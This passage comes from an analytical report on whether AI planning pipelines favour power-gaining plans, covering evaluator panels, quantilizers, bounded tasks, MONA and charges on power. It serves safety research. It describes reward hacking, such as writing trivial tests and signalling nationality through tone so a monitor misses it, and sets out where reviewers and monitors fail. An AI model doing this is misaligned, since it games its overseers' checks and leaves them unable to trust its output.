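Cappelen and colleagues accept that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals, and they cite Tarsney's work as a sign that the question is still open. They suggest assuming more about the environment instead. If people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and frustrated their goals, a desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. A proposer with no stake in its own future wouldn't react to such treatment. But assumptions about the environment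 still help with pipelines, because the advantage of a power-gaining plan also depends on the environment. Owning the vial manufacturer adds far more to the chance of success during a shortage than when a dozen firms have vials to spare.

The complaint that the biases are weak also has a simpler reply. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Much smaller chances add up if a pipeline handles many tasks. If the chance of selecting a power-gaining plan is 2 per cent on each of 100 independent tasks, the probability of selecting at least one is about 87 per cent.

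### Power for those with modest means

Tarsney comes closest to defending the thesis. In his most favourable case, one position expands the available chances in every direction, as having more money might, and almost any agent that maximises expected utility will prefer it. Gallow had called a similar result uninteresting because power that requires no sacrifice is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his result also implies that such agents would give something up or run some risk to get the better position.

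Most real choices are less clear-cut, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. A case with four outcomes shows why. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

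| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it in the first position | Chance of getting it in the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three acceptable outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| One particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first position, and one that is hard to please chooses the second, so neither position gives more power in general.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more for agents that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power helps with almost every goal. A health ministry usually operates among many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little about what agents will do in those conditions.

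He leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and would pay heavily for failure. For an evaluator that ranks plans by probability of success, the calculation is short. Let m be the modest plan's chance of success. Let s be the chance that an attempt to gain near-total control works, and suppose that the plant is then certain to open. If the attempt fails, the plant still opens with probability f. The attempt gets the higher score if

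s + (1 − s)f > m, which means s > (m − f)/(1 − f).

Suppose the modest plan has a 70 per cent chance of success. If a failed attempt to gain power would ruin the project, the attempt needs more than a 70 per cent chance of working to score higher than the modest plan. If failure would still leave a 50 per cent chance of a plant, the attempt needs more than 40 per cent. A pipeline with limited means will rarely reach either figure. But if the task is so hard that the modest plan would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, an attempt with a 6 per cent chance scores higher even if failure ruins everything. Limited means therefore protect much better on ordinary tasks than on nearly impossible ones.

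The ministry also needs power only over whatever might delay one plant, and it may be able to afford that. If only two firms in the region make vials and both are for sale, the ministry can gain near-absolute control of the vial supply with a fairly ordinary budget. Buying one firm out of forty would gain it little. Tarsney's contrast between a dominant agent and a crowded world can therefore apply to a single market, where a buyer with a modest budget may be dominant.

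### The claim that survives

The objections defeat the claim that evaluators favour power-gaining plans whatever criteria they use. They also show that the theorems don't imply human disempowerment, which would require plans for near-total control that have a realistic chance of success.

The objections do not refute a narrower claim. An evaluator that scores plans by their results will prefer a power-gaining plan to its rivals if the power adds more to the score than the costs and harms counted by the criterion subtract. This is almost true by definition and does not depend on a theorem about rearranged goals. Its practical importance depends on how often the condition holds. It should hold most often for long or difficult tasks in which a few suppliers or officials could cause failure, under criteria that leave out costs and effects on other people. A language model with its own values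 could be an exception, but only if those values lower the score of a plan that it expects to work.

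## Does it help to use several evaluators, or to accept a good-enough plan?

A ministry that distrusts its evaluator could add others with different criteria, in the hope that their biases cancel out. It could also accept a good-enough plan instead of insisting on the best one. Both changes are attractive because neither requires defining or measuring power.

### Criteria that agree

Drexler's scheme selects plans with the help of "diverse, independent" evaluation mechanisms. But different criteria can cancel a preference only where they disagree. A third plan for the vaccine plant, the lobbying plan, combines the modest plan with the campaign to repeal the inspection rule. With the figures used earlier, repeal adds 5 percentage points to the probability of success and saves $13 million. If repeal also saves time, evaluators for success, cost and speed will all prefer the lobbying plan to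 the modest one, and so will any sensible way of combining their scores.

The ways of combining scores do differ over the ambitious plan, which also buys the suppliers. Suppose the three evaluators give these scores out of 100:

| Plan | Success | Cost | Speed | Average | Sum of ranks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63 | 8 |
| Lobbying | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 4 |
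| Ambitious | 85 | 20 | 65 | 57 | 6 |

If the ministry averages the scores, the ambitious plan comes last, because its very low score for cost outweighs its advantage in success. If the ministry adds up ranks, the ambitious plan moves ahead of the modest one, because two of the three evaluators score it higher and the size of the extra cost no longer counts. If each evaluator can veto any plan it scores below 50, the cost evaluator rules out the ambitious plan. The lobbying plan wins under all three rules. Neither it nor the modest plan is vetoed, and all three evaluators score it higher than the modest plan.

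The retargetability theorem can also apply to a panel of evaluators. The average of several criteria is itself a criterion, so a panel that averages its scores counts as a single evaluator. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that the tendency to favour plans that gain power persists when several procedures of the kind they cover are mixed, for example by tossing a coin to decide which one chooses. A panel falls outside the theorem only if at least one member's criterion stays fixed when the others change, as it would for an evaluator that always objects to power.

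### Requiring everyone's approval

An extension of the toy model, also original to this report, shows how requiring unanimous approval affects plans that leave options open. As before, an ordinary plan leads to one outcome, and a power-gaining plan leaves nine open for a later choice. Each evaluator now gives every outcome an independent score between 0 and 1, and approves outcomes that score above 0.5. A plan passes if it has at least one outcome that every evaluator approves.

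With one evaluator, an ordinary plan passes half the time. The power-gaining plan fails only if all nine outcomes score below 0.5, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8 per cent. With three evaluators, the chance that all three approve a given outcome is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, and the power-gaining plan passes with probability 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁹, or about 70 per cent.

| Evaluators who must approve | Ordinary plan passes | Power-gaining plan passes | Relative advantage |
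|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.8% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 69.9% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24.9% | 8.0 |

Adding evaluators makes every plan less likely to pass, especially plans with only one way to satisfy them all. The relative advantage of the power-gaining plan approaches 9 as the number of evaluators grows. If the ministry builds nothing when no plan passes, a larger panel still reduces the number of power-gaining plans that go ahead. But a ministry that needs a plant will probably ask for more proposals. If one proposal in ten is power-gaining and the ministry takes the first that passes, it chooses a power-gaining plan 18 per cent of the time with one evaluator and 38 per cent with three.

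The advantage is larger still if the evaluators don't have to agree on an outcome. If each approves a plan when it finds at least one possible outcome acceptable, the power-gaining plan passes a panel of three 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for an ordinary plan. Similarly, the members of a committee might all support buying a plot of land because each has a different use for it in mind.

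Independence makes the problem worse in this model. If the three evaluators always gave the same scores, they would act as one evaluator, and the relative advantage would fall back to 2. Drexler wants independence mainly to protect against error and collusion, and it may well do that, but it doesn't protect against a plan that wins by offering something to every evaluator.

### A reviewer who looks only for unneeded power

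The ministry could instead assign one member of the panel to object to any power that a plan gains but doesn't need. Measuring unneeded power is a separate problem, and even a perfect measure would achieve little if the other evaluators could outvote this reviewer.

Suppose the reviewer objects to the lobbying plan in the table of scores. That plan leads the modest one by 20 points on success, cost and speed combined. If the ministry averages those three scores with the reviewer's, the lobbying plan still wins unless the reviewer scores it more than 20 points below the modest plan. If the ministry adds up ranks, the lobbying plan wins even when the reviewer ranks it last. If the reviewer could veto the lobbying plan, the modest plan would win.

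The veto needn't be perfect to reverse the advantage of power-gaining plans. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 per cent of these plans and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of ordinary ones. With three other evaluators in the toy model, a power-gaining plan's chance of passing falls from 69.9 to 7.0 per cent, while an ordinary plan's falls only from 12.5 to 11.9 per cent.

A less careful reviewer might not remove the advantage of power-gaining plans. If we ignore wrongful rejections, the reviewer has to catch more than half of these plans to do so when there is one other evaluator, and more than 82 per cent when there are three. Each evaluator the ministry adds for some other purpose therefore raises the share the reviewer has to catch.

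### Panels that share mistakes

A ministry might appoint several reviewers to check whether plans gain power, in case one misses something. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of power-gaining plans and their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss only 4 per cent. The second reviewer doesn't help if both miss the same plans.

Research on language models used as judges suggests that the second case is a serious possibility. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges, and estimated that the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated errors, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation, gives the same figure. It also implies that adding more judges with this correlation could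 never provide more information than about 4.8 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

Using different kinds of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study lists possible causes, such as overly literal reading and shared assumptions from training, but its data could not distinguish between them.

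In a pipeline, the errors that matter most may be those the evaluator shares with the proposer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company or family. By analogy, a reviewer that would have bought the suppliers itself may not see buying them as unnecessary. None of these studies tested whether judges approve plans that gain power, so the analogy is only suggestive.

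The evidence supports giving a good reviewer a veto rather than one vote among many. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge was more accurate than a majority vote of the whole panel, because redundant votes from weaker judges diluted the best judge's vote. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the errors and choose the method. For the ministry, these examples would have to include plans that experts had already checked for unneeded power.

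### Taking any plan above a bar

Satisficing means setting a minimum score and choosing at random among the plans that reach it. This seems to address the worry that an evaluator pushes too hard for success. If the minimum is a 65 per cent chance of success, a plan with an 85 per cent chance gets no preference over one with 70 per cent.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficing preserves the tendency in their theorem. In their Pac-Man example, the ghost, the cherry and the apple score 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A player who accepts any score of at least 3 chooses at random between the outcomes that score 10 and 5. The player always survives under the two orders that give the ghost 0, and has an even chance of surviving under the other four. No order makes death more likely than survival. Satisficing preserves the tendency because the choice depends only on scores, so swapping the scores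 of two outcomes also swaps their chances of being chosen.

Averaged over the six orders, this player meets the ghost a third of the time, which is the ghost's share of the three outcomes. So the theorem again doesn't show that selection adds anything, but the toy model can show that it does.

This second extension of the toy model is also original to this report. One evaluator judges ten proposals, one of which is a power-gaining plan with nine open outcomes. If the bar is t, an ordinary plan passes with probability 1 − t and the power-gaining plan with probability 1 − t⁹. The last column gives the power-gaining plan's share of the expected number of plans above the bar. This is also the chance that the ministry ends up with a power-gaining plan if it takes the first acceptable one from a long stream of proposals in the same proportions.

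| Bar | Ordinary plan passes | Power-gaining plan passes | Power-gaining share above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.8% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 61% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 9% | 49% |

As the bar approaches 1, the share approaches 50 per cent, the same as when the evaluator always picks the best plan. A low bar therefore considerably weakens the tendency to favour plans that gain power, but can't reverse it, because a plan with nine open outcomes passes whenever a plan with only one of them would, and sometimes when that plan would fail.

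A bar also helps only if ordinary plans can reach it. If a ministry insists on an 80 per cent chance of success, only the ambitious plan qualifies. On a very hard task, any useful bar may exclude every ordinary plan.

The rule for choosing among the acceptable plans also matters. Many people would choose the cheapest plan with at least a 65 per cent chance of success. In the vaccine example, this modest-sounding rule selects the lobbying plan.

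### Sampling from plans that people would make

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a version of satisficing that relies on what people normally do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, chooses at random from the top fraction of a trusted base distribution, such as the plans a human might make, weighted by how likely a human is to make them.

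To build one, the ministry would choose a fraction q, such as 0.1, and sort the plans in the base distribution by score. It would keep the highest-scoring plans that together make up a tenth of the probability, then draw one of them with the same relative weights as in the base. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property on which the safety argument rests:

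(chance that the quantilizer picks a plan) ≤ (chance of that plan in the base) ÷ q.

If each plan does some harm, possibly zero, that the score leaves out, multiplying both sides by that harm and adding up over all plans gives Taylor's bound, that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Taylor also shows that no other strategy that limits harm in this way does better.

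Suppose one human plan in a thousand involves buying up an industry. A 0.1-quantilizer picks such a plan at most 1 per cent of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 10 per cent, even if the evaluator gives these plans the highest scores.

Keeping the best of ten plans from the same base carries the same 1 per cent risk, but keeping the best of ten thousand selects a power-gaining plan almost every time, as in the earlier calculation. A 0.1-quantilizer with ten thousand proposals still picks at random from the top thousand.

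### Why the choice of base matters

Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers still tend to favour plans that gain power if their base distribution is uniform. A uniform distribution gives every available plan the same probability, so it doesn't make ordinary plans more likely, and only the scores affect the quantilizer's choice.

A base of human plans can break this link, because swapping the scores of two plans doesn't change how often people make them. In the earlier example, "plant only" makes up 98 per cent of the base, and an export business and control of vials make up 1 per cent each. Under the two criteria that rank "plant only" last, the top tenth of the base includes both rare outcomes, which account for 2 percentage points, and "plant only" fills the other 8. A 0.1-quantilizer still chooses "plant only" 80 per cent of the time. The quantilizer favours "plant only" under all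 six orders of the scores.

The protection disappears if q is too small. When q is below 4 per cent, the quantilizer is more likely than not to buy the suppliers under the two orders that rank "plant only" last. When q is below 2 per cent, this is true under four of the six orders, and the tendency described by the theorem returns.

Quantilizers also offer little protection against power-gaining plans that are common. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid seizing resources if this is very rare in its base. Taking over a country may be that rare, but companies and governments often lobby against rules they dislike. If a tenth of human plans for a vaccine plant included such lobbying, and the evaluator scored all of those plans above the rest, a 0.1-quantilizer would always choose a plan that included lobbying, and would still be within Taylor's bound.

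Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly when they make repeated choices, as Taylor found. Suppose the ministry chooses a site, a supply strategy and a regulatory strategy with three separate 0.1-quantilizers. Each can make an option up to 10 times as likely as it would be if a human chose, so a particular combination of the three could be up to 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. Applying one quantilizer to complete plans keeps the limit at 10, but requires a base distribution of complete plans.

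One old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might simply build a maximiser, which would easily reach the bar. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely would. But as more people hand their planning to AI systems, a base built from recent human plans may come to include building a maximiser quite often.

### How much selection is too much?

The bound on harm also shows when stronger selection stops being worthwhile. In Carey's version, a plan's true value is its score plus a part that the score leaves out. If that part can only lower the value, and lowers it by at most k on average across human plans, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose the scores of human plans are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and k is 1.

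| Fraction of human plans kept | Average score | Largest possible average hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| Top 50% | 68 | 2 | 66 |
| Top 10% | 78 | 10 | 68 |
| Top 1% | 87 | 100 | −13 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and the actual result could be much better. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows a similar pattern without assuming the worst. A generator produces a good output (true value 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. A flawed score ranks the bad output first and the good one second. Applying a quantilizer to these figures gives an average true value of 0.74 with no selection, 0.88 for the top half, 0.80 for the top tenth, 0.70 for the top twentieth and 0.40 for the top 2 per cent, which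 contains only the bad output.

But mild selection doesn't always help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculated the effect of increasingly strong optimisation with two flawed scores. With one, the average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40. With the other, it fell from the start, because the score favoured a bad output that was already easy to reach. A survey of such failures, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also concludes that weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable score. In the vaccine example, the lobbying plan is also easy to reach, because it differs from the modest plan by a single step.

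Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, training them on human play and giving them a misleading score. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In another, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximised the score exploited it in all three games and did badly at the real task. Quantilizers did better than these systems every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of human attempts. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory provided a guarantee only for the pinball game, so it was a poor guide to where quantilizers would work best. Learning to copy a selected group of players introduces errors that the guarantee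 does not account for.

### Imitating people

If q is 1, the quantilizer keeps every plan in the base and the score has no effect. The pipeline then imitates human planners, so changing the criterion can't redirect it towards power. Imitation is also the only strategy for which Carey could prove any guarantee when the score might leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms.

Imitation keeps the power-gaining plans that people already make. If 10 per cent of human planners would lobby against the inspection rule, 10 per cent of imitated plans would include that lobbying too, and a pipeline that handles thousands of projects might lobby far more than any single ministry could. The selection lift of 1 means only that the evaluator does not increase the share of such plans.

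The proposer also has to keep imitating people. One that learned from human plans resembles the human base at first, but if its developers then train it to write plans that score well, some of the selection happens in the proposer. A quantilizer that uses this proposer's output as its base would still satisfy Taylor's bound, but the bound would no longer be relative to what people do.

An imitator of human planners performs only about as well as the average planner it copies, although it may be much faster and cheaper. This could be acceptable for a vaccine plant, since experienced people already know how to build one. Quantilizing recovers some of the lost performance, but it limits the chance of picking a rare successful plan just as it does a rare harmful one. If only one human plan in a million for whole-brain emulation would work, a 0.01-quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance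 of picking one that works. To improve those odds, a ministry would have to select more strongly or use a proposer that plans in ways people do not, and either change would give up some of the protection that comes from drawing on human plans.

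## Do limits on time, budget and scope remove the advantage?

Drexler proposes addressing power-seeking by giving pipelines bounded tasks instead of open-ended goals. He developed the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that set out his model of AI as separate services. The online forum LessWrong defines such a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

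The health ministry's project is limited to one vaccine plant and three years. Suppose the ministry also limits extra spending to $50 million. That rules out buying the vial and filter firms. The spare sites and the lobbying cost only $42 million together, so an evaluator that ranks plans by success will still choose both. The budget reduces how much power the winning plan gains, but it doesn't change the evaluator's preference among plans that fit the budget.

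### Looking only one step ahead

The mathematics supports Drexler most clearly in the extreme case of an agent that cares only about the reward of the next state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* considers such an agent, which has a discount rate of zero. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the next state on the left is as likely to have the higher reward as the next state on the right. Going right is then no more likely to be optimal than going left, even though it leaves more options open.

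A small example shows how the tendency returns as the future starts to count. Suppose an agent chooses between a narrow branch and a wide one. Each begins with one state, after which the narrow branch offers a single final state and the wide branch a choice of three. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the final reward counts γ times as much as the earlier one. The probability that the wide branch is better is

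0.5 + 0.25γ − 0.075γ².

This gives 50 per cent when γ is 0, about 52 per cent when it is 0.1, 61 per cent when it is 0.5 and 67.5 per cent when it is 1. A short horizon therefore weakens the preference for options, but only a single-step horizon removes it.

In one experiment, programmers made a chess program score every position at random, then played versions that searched to different depths against each other. The versions that looked further ahead consistently won, apparently because they chose moves that gave their pieces more freedom to move. A program that scores positions at random and looks only one move ahead does not favour such moves.

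Unlike a one-step agent, which counts only its immediate reward, an evaluator with a three-year deadline counts everything that helps the plant open within three years, including a supplier bought in the first month. The result for one-step agents also depends on rewards that don't themselves favour power. If the criterion gave points for assets held today, buying a firm would win at any horizon.

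### When does it pay to expand?

Suppose the plant is running and has an order to fill. Under the direct plan, it makes 10 batches a day from the start. Under the expanding plan, it makes nothing for five days while it builds capacity, then makes 20 batches a day. Under either plan, it has made 100 batches by the end of day 10.

| Size of order | Direct plan finishes in | Expanding plan finishes in |
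|---|---|---|
| 60 batches | 6 days | 8 days |
| 100 batches | 10 days | 10 days |
| 200 batches | 20 days | 15 days |

An evaluator that ranks plans by speed puts the direct plan first for the small order and the expanding plan first for the large one. This supports Drexler, because limiting the size of the task changes which plan ranks first, even if nobody defines power or forbids expansion.

A deadline can favour either the direct plan or the expanding one. If the ministry wants as many batches as possible within eight days, the direct plan produces 80 and the expanding plan 60. But if it wants 200 batches within 16 days, only the expanding plan can meet the deadline. So a tight deadline discourages expansion only if the task is small enough to finish without it.

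The break-even point also depends on how quickly the plant can expand. If building the extra capacity took one day instead of five, expansion would save time on any order above 20 batches, and the 60-batch order would take four days instead of six. A more capable proposer may find faster ways to expand, so a limit that favours direct plans now may not do so later.

### A bounded goal can justify unbounded effort

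Limiting the result doesn't limit what a pipeline does to make that result more certain. Suppose the plant needs one working supplier of filters, and each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance that the plant gets its filters is 90 per cent with one supplier, 99 per cent with two and 99.9 per cent with three. An evaluator that ranks plans by probability of success always prefers one more supplier, even though the goal is a single plant and the benefit shrinks tenfold with each addition.

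With a target of 95 per cent, the ministry stops at two suppliers if it takes the smallest plan that reaches the target. If it chose at random among all the plans above 95 per cent, it might still end up with five.

Suppliers rarely fail independently, which makes the choice of target harder. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that the port closes and stops every delivery. Three suppliers then give a 97.9 per cent chance of success, and adding more cannot raise it above 98. A fourth supplier would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while control of the port could add about two points. An evaluator that maximises success would therefore favour controlling the port over adding suppliers. Two suppliers would still meet a target of 95 per cent, but a target of 99 per cent would require the ministry to address the risk of closure.

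A spending limit would also end the search for more suppliers, but the chosen plan will tend to spend the whole budget if any useful step remains.

### Replacing foresight with approval

A designer could also limit how far ahead an AI system optimises and have an overseer supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

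Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, so a system can learn to prepare a hack early and benefit later. Under MONA, the credit for an action is

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The optimisation gives later rewards no weight (a discount rate of zero). Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a poor action look promising to the overseer.

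"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that involved language models, both methods used the same rewards. In one of these, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, then wrote code that passed it but didn't solve the problem. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The prompt had told both models to act as bad programmers, which left room for improvement but makes the setting somewhat artificial.

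In the other language-model setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way scored above that limit by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, which conveyed nationality without mentioning it. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

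The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The game was meant to end when a camera detected the first box falling in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Agents with a longer horizon learned to do this, while agents that optimised only the next step, with accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended.

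*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines data that the original researchers released from neural-network versions of this game. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best reported run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

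That run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. Longer training might bring back the useful behaviour, the hacking or both.

### Does foresight bring back the preference for power?

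Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the best possible continuation, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original task over its full length. They present this as good news because it shows a short-sighted system can still perform well. It also means that the MONA policy will gain power whenever the best policy for the original task does.

The system's effective horizon is its overseer's horizon, as the order for 200 batches shows. An overseer who counts only today's output will approve of direct production, because 10 batches are better than none. One who looks a week ahead will also approve of it, because it yields 70 batches and building yields 40. An overseer who considers the whole order will approve of building, because a day of building puts the plant on course to finish in 15 days, while a day of direct production followed by the best continuation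 would take 15.5 days in total.

MONA does make it less likely that a system will gain power for reasons the overseer can't follow. This matters if the danger is a series of steps whose purpose becomes clear only at the end. It matters less for the vaccine plant, because anyone can see why owning the vial manufacturer would help. To block the purchase, the overseer must judge whether it is acceptable as well as whether it is useful.

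How the overseer decides on approval also matters, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods. At the cautious end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task in their own way. A more permissive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system finishes the task, or asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. The market price would probably reflect the value of buying the suppliers, which might raise the approval even if nobody intended to favour acquisition. At the other extreme, the approval depends on what actually happens, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

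The loan experiment shows what can go wrong towards that end of the range. When the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made from it, the system again learned to signal nationality through tone. A ministry that retrained its evaluator on which plants had opened on time would move the same way. Its forecasts would improve, but approval would depend more on whatever had made those plants succeed, including any power their builders had gained.

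MONA trains systems that act in steps, whereas many pipelines would score a complete plan at once. If the whole plan counts as one step, MONA offers no protection against a plan that is harmful but scores well. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. For the ministry, this would mean approving the lease, the orders and the regulatory work separately, which fits Drexler's proposal that executors should act in small increments. A system trained with MONA would also have difficulty learning good strategies that its overseer didn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

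### What the limits leave out

A budget limits only the spending that is charged to it. The ministry could control the vial supply without buying the manufacturer, by promising it all future orders if it agreed to supply no one else. It could borrow the purchase price against the manufacturer's own assets. It could also lobby through officials whose salaries come from another department. None of these steps has to appear as a large cost in the plan, so a spending limit would favour them over a purchase charged to the budget.

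A time limit usually covers the task but not what the plan acquires. The ministry may stop counting results after three years, but it still owns the land and the firms, and a repealed rule stays repealed. To prevent this, the task would have to include selling or returning whatever the project no longer needs, but some gains, such as knowledge of competitors' plans or a regulator's loyalty, can't be returned.

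Small gains can also accumulate over a series of short tasks. Suppose the ministry gives the plant one order for 60 batches after another, and each plan may include half a day of work that raises capacity by 20 per cent. Without the work, the first order takes 6 days. With it, the order takes 0.5 + 60/12 = 5.5 days, so the evaluator chooses to expand. The next orders start with the added capacity:

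| Order | Capacity at the start, batches a day | Time without expanding | Time with expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.00 days | 5.50 days |
| 2 | 12.0 | 5.00 days | 4.67 days |
| 3 | 14.4 | 4.17 days | 3.97 days |
| 4 | 17.3 | 3.47 days | 3.39 days |
| 5 | 20.7 | 2.89 days | 2.91 days |

After four orders the plant has doubled its capacity, although a single order for 60 batches would not have justified the five-day expansion. Each decision was correct for its own task, and no evaluator compared the plant's capacity before the first order with its capacity after the fourth. Expansion stops at the fifth order because the remaining gain is too small, but it would continue if the orders were larger or the expansion faster. More factory capacity may be harmless, but the same arithmetic applies if each task adds an exclusive contract or an exemption from a rule.

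Splitting work into separate tasks also prevents some worthwhile investments, which gives people a reason to combine the tasks. If the five-day expansion were the only one available, ten separate orders for 60 batches would take 60 days, because the direct plan is faster for each one. A single order for 600 would take 35 days with the expansion. A ministry that noticed the difference would probably combine its ten tasks into one, removing the limit that had favoured the direct plan.

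### A checklist for criteria

The second essay in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* sets out what must be true of an AI system before it seeks power in the way people usually fear. These conditions can help check which criteria could favour plans that gain power. Two of them concern the system's goals. The system must be motivated at least partly by outcomes in the world, and its horizon must be long enough for it to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into other computers for more processing power, but it might not have time.

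Carlsmith discusses systems that gain power in ways nobody intended, whereas the vaccine pipeline may do nothing that the ministry would forbid. His conditions are still quite easy to apply to the pipeline, because by "motivations" he means the criteria a system uses to choose among plans. He also says that his discussion applies to an agent built from separate AI parts, taken as a whole.

| Criterion | Does it score outcomes? | Is there time to gain power and use it? |
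|---|---|---|
| Every step is on an approved list | No | Irrelevant |
| Batches made this week | Yes | Only if expansion takes a few days at most |
| Plant opens within three years | Yes | Yes, for buying suppliers |
| Company's growth over five years | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer's approval of the next step | Through the overseer's predictions | As far ahead as the overseer looks |

A criterion that fails either test gives a pipeline no incentive to gain power as a means to an end, though it may reward power directly, as a score based on assets held today would. Even if a criterion passes both tests, it may still favour a modest plan, because gaining power improves a plan's score only if the power adds more to the score than acquiring it takes away.

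Carlsmith sees no strong argument that AI systems with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful, and thinks many tasks are too short for even a highly competent system to benefit from gaining resources on a large scale. This supports Drexler's approach for much everyday work. But Carlsmith also expects people to want help with longer tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio or growing a company over five years. Drexler recommends pipelines for building factories and developing drugs. These projects take long enough for a firm to buy its suppliers and benefit from owning them.

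A criterion can also have a longer horizon than intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless and interprets this as minimising harm even in the distant future. The ministry might similarly add patient safety to its three-year criterion without setting a time limit for it. An evaluator that counted every patient the plant might ever treat would then have a reason to favour plans that secured the plant's supplies for decades.

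## Can an evaluator penalise power directly?

Limits on time and money restrict what a plan can do, but within those limits the evaluator still gives full credit for whatever power helps. The ministry could change the score itself by subtracting points for power:

score = task score − charge × power gained.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, contains a similar idea under the heading "Penalize Influence". An agent would avoid positions from which it could easily cause side effects, even when those positions are convenient. Side effects are changes that the task doesn't call for, such as a cleaning robot knocking over furniture.

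### Why a charge escapes the theorems

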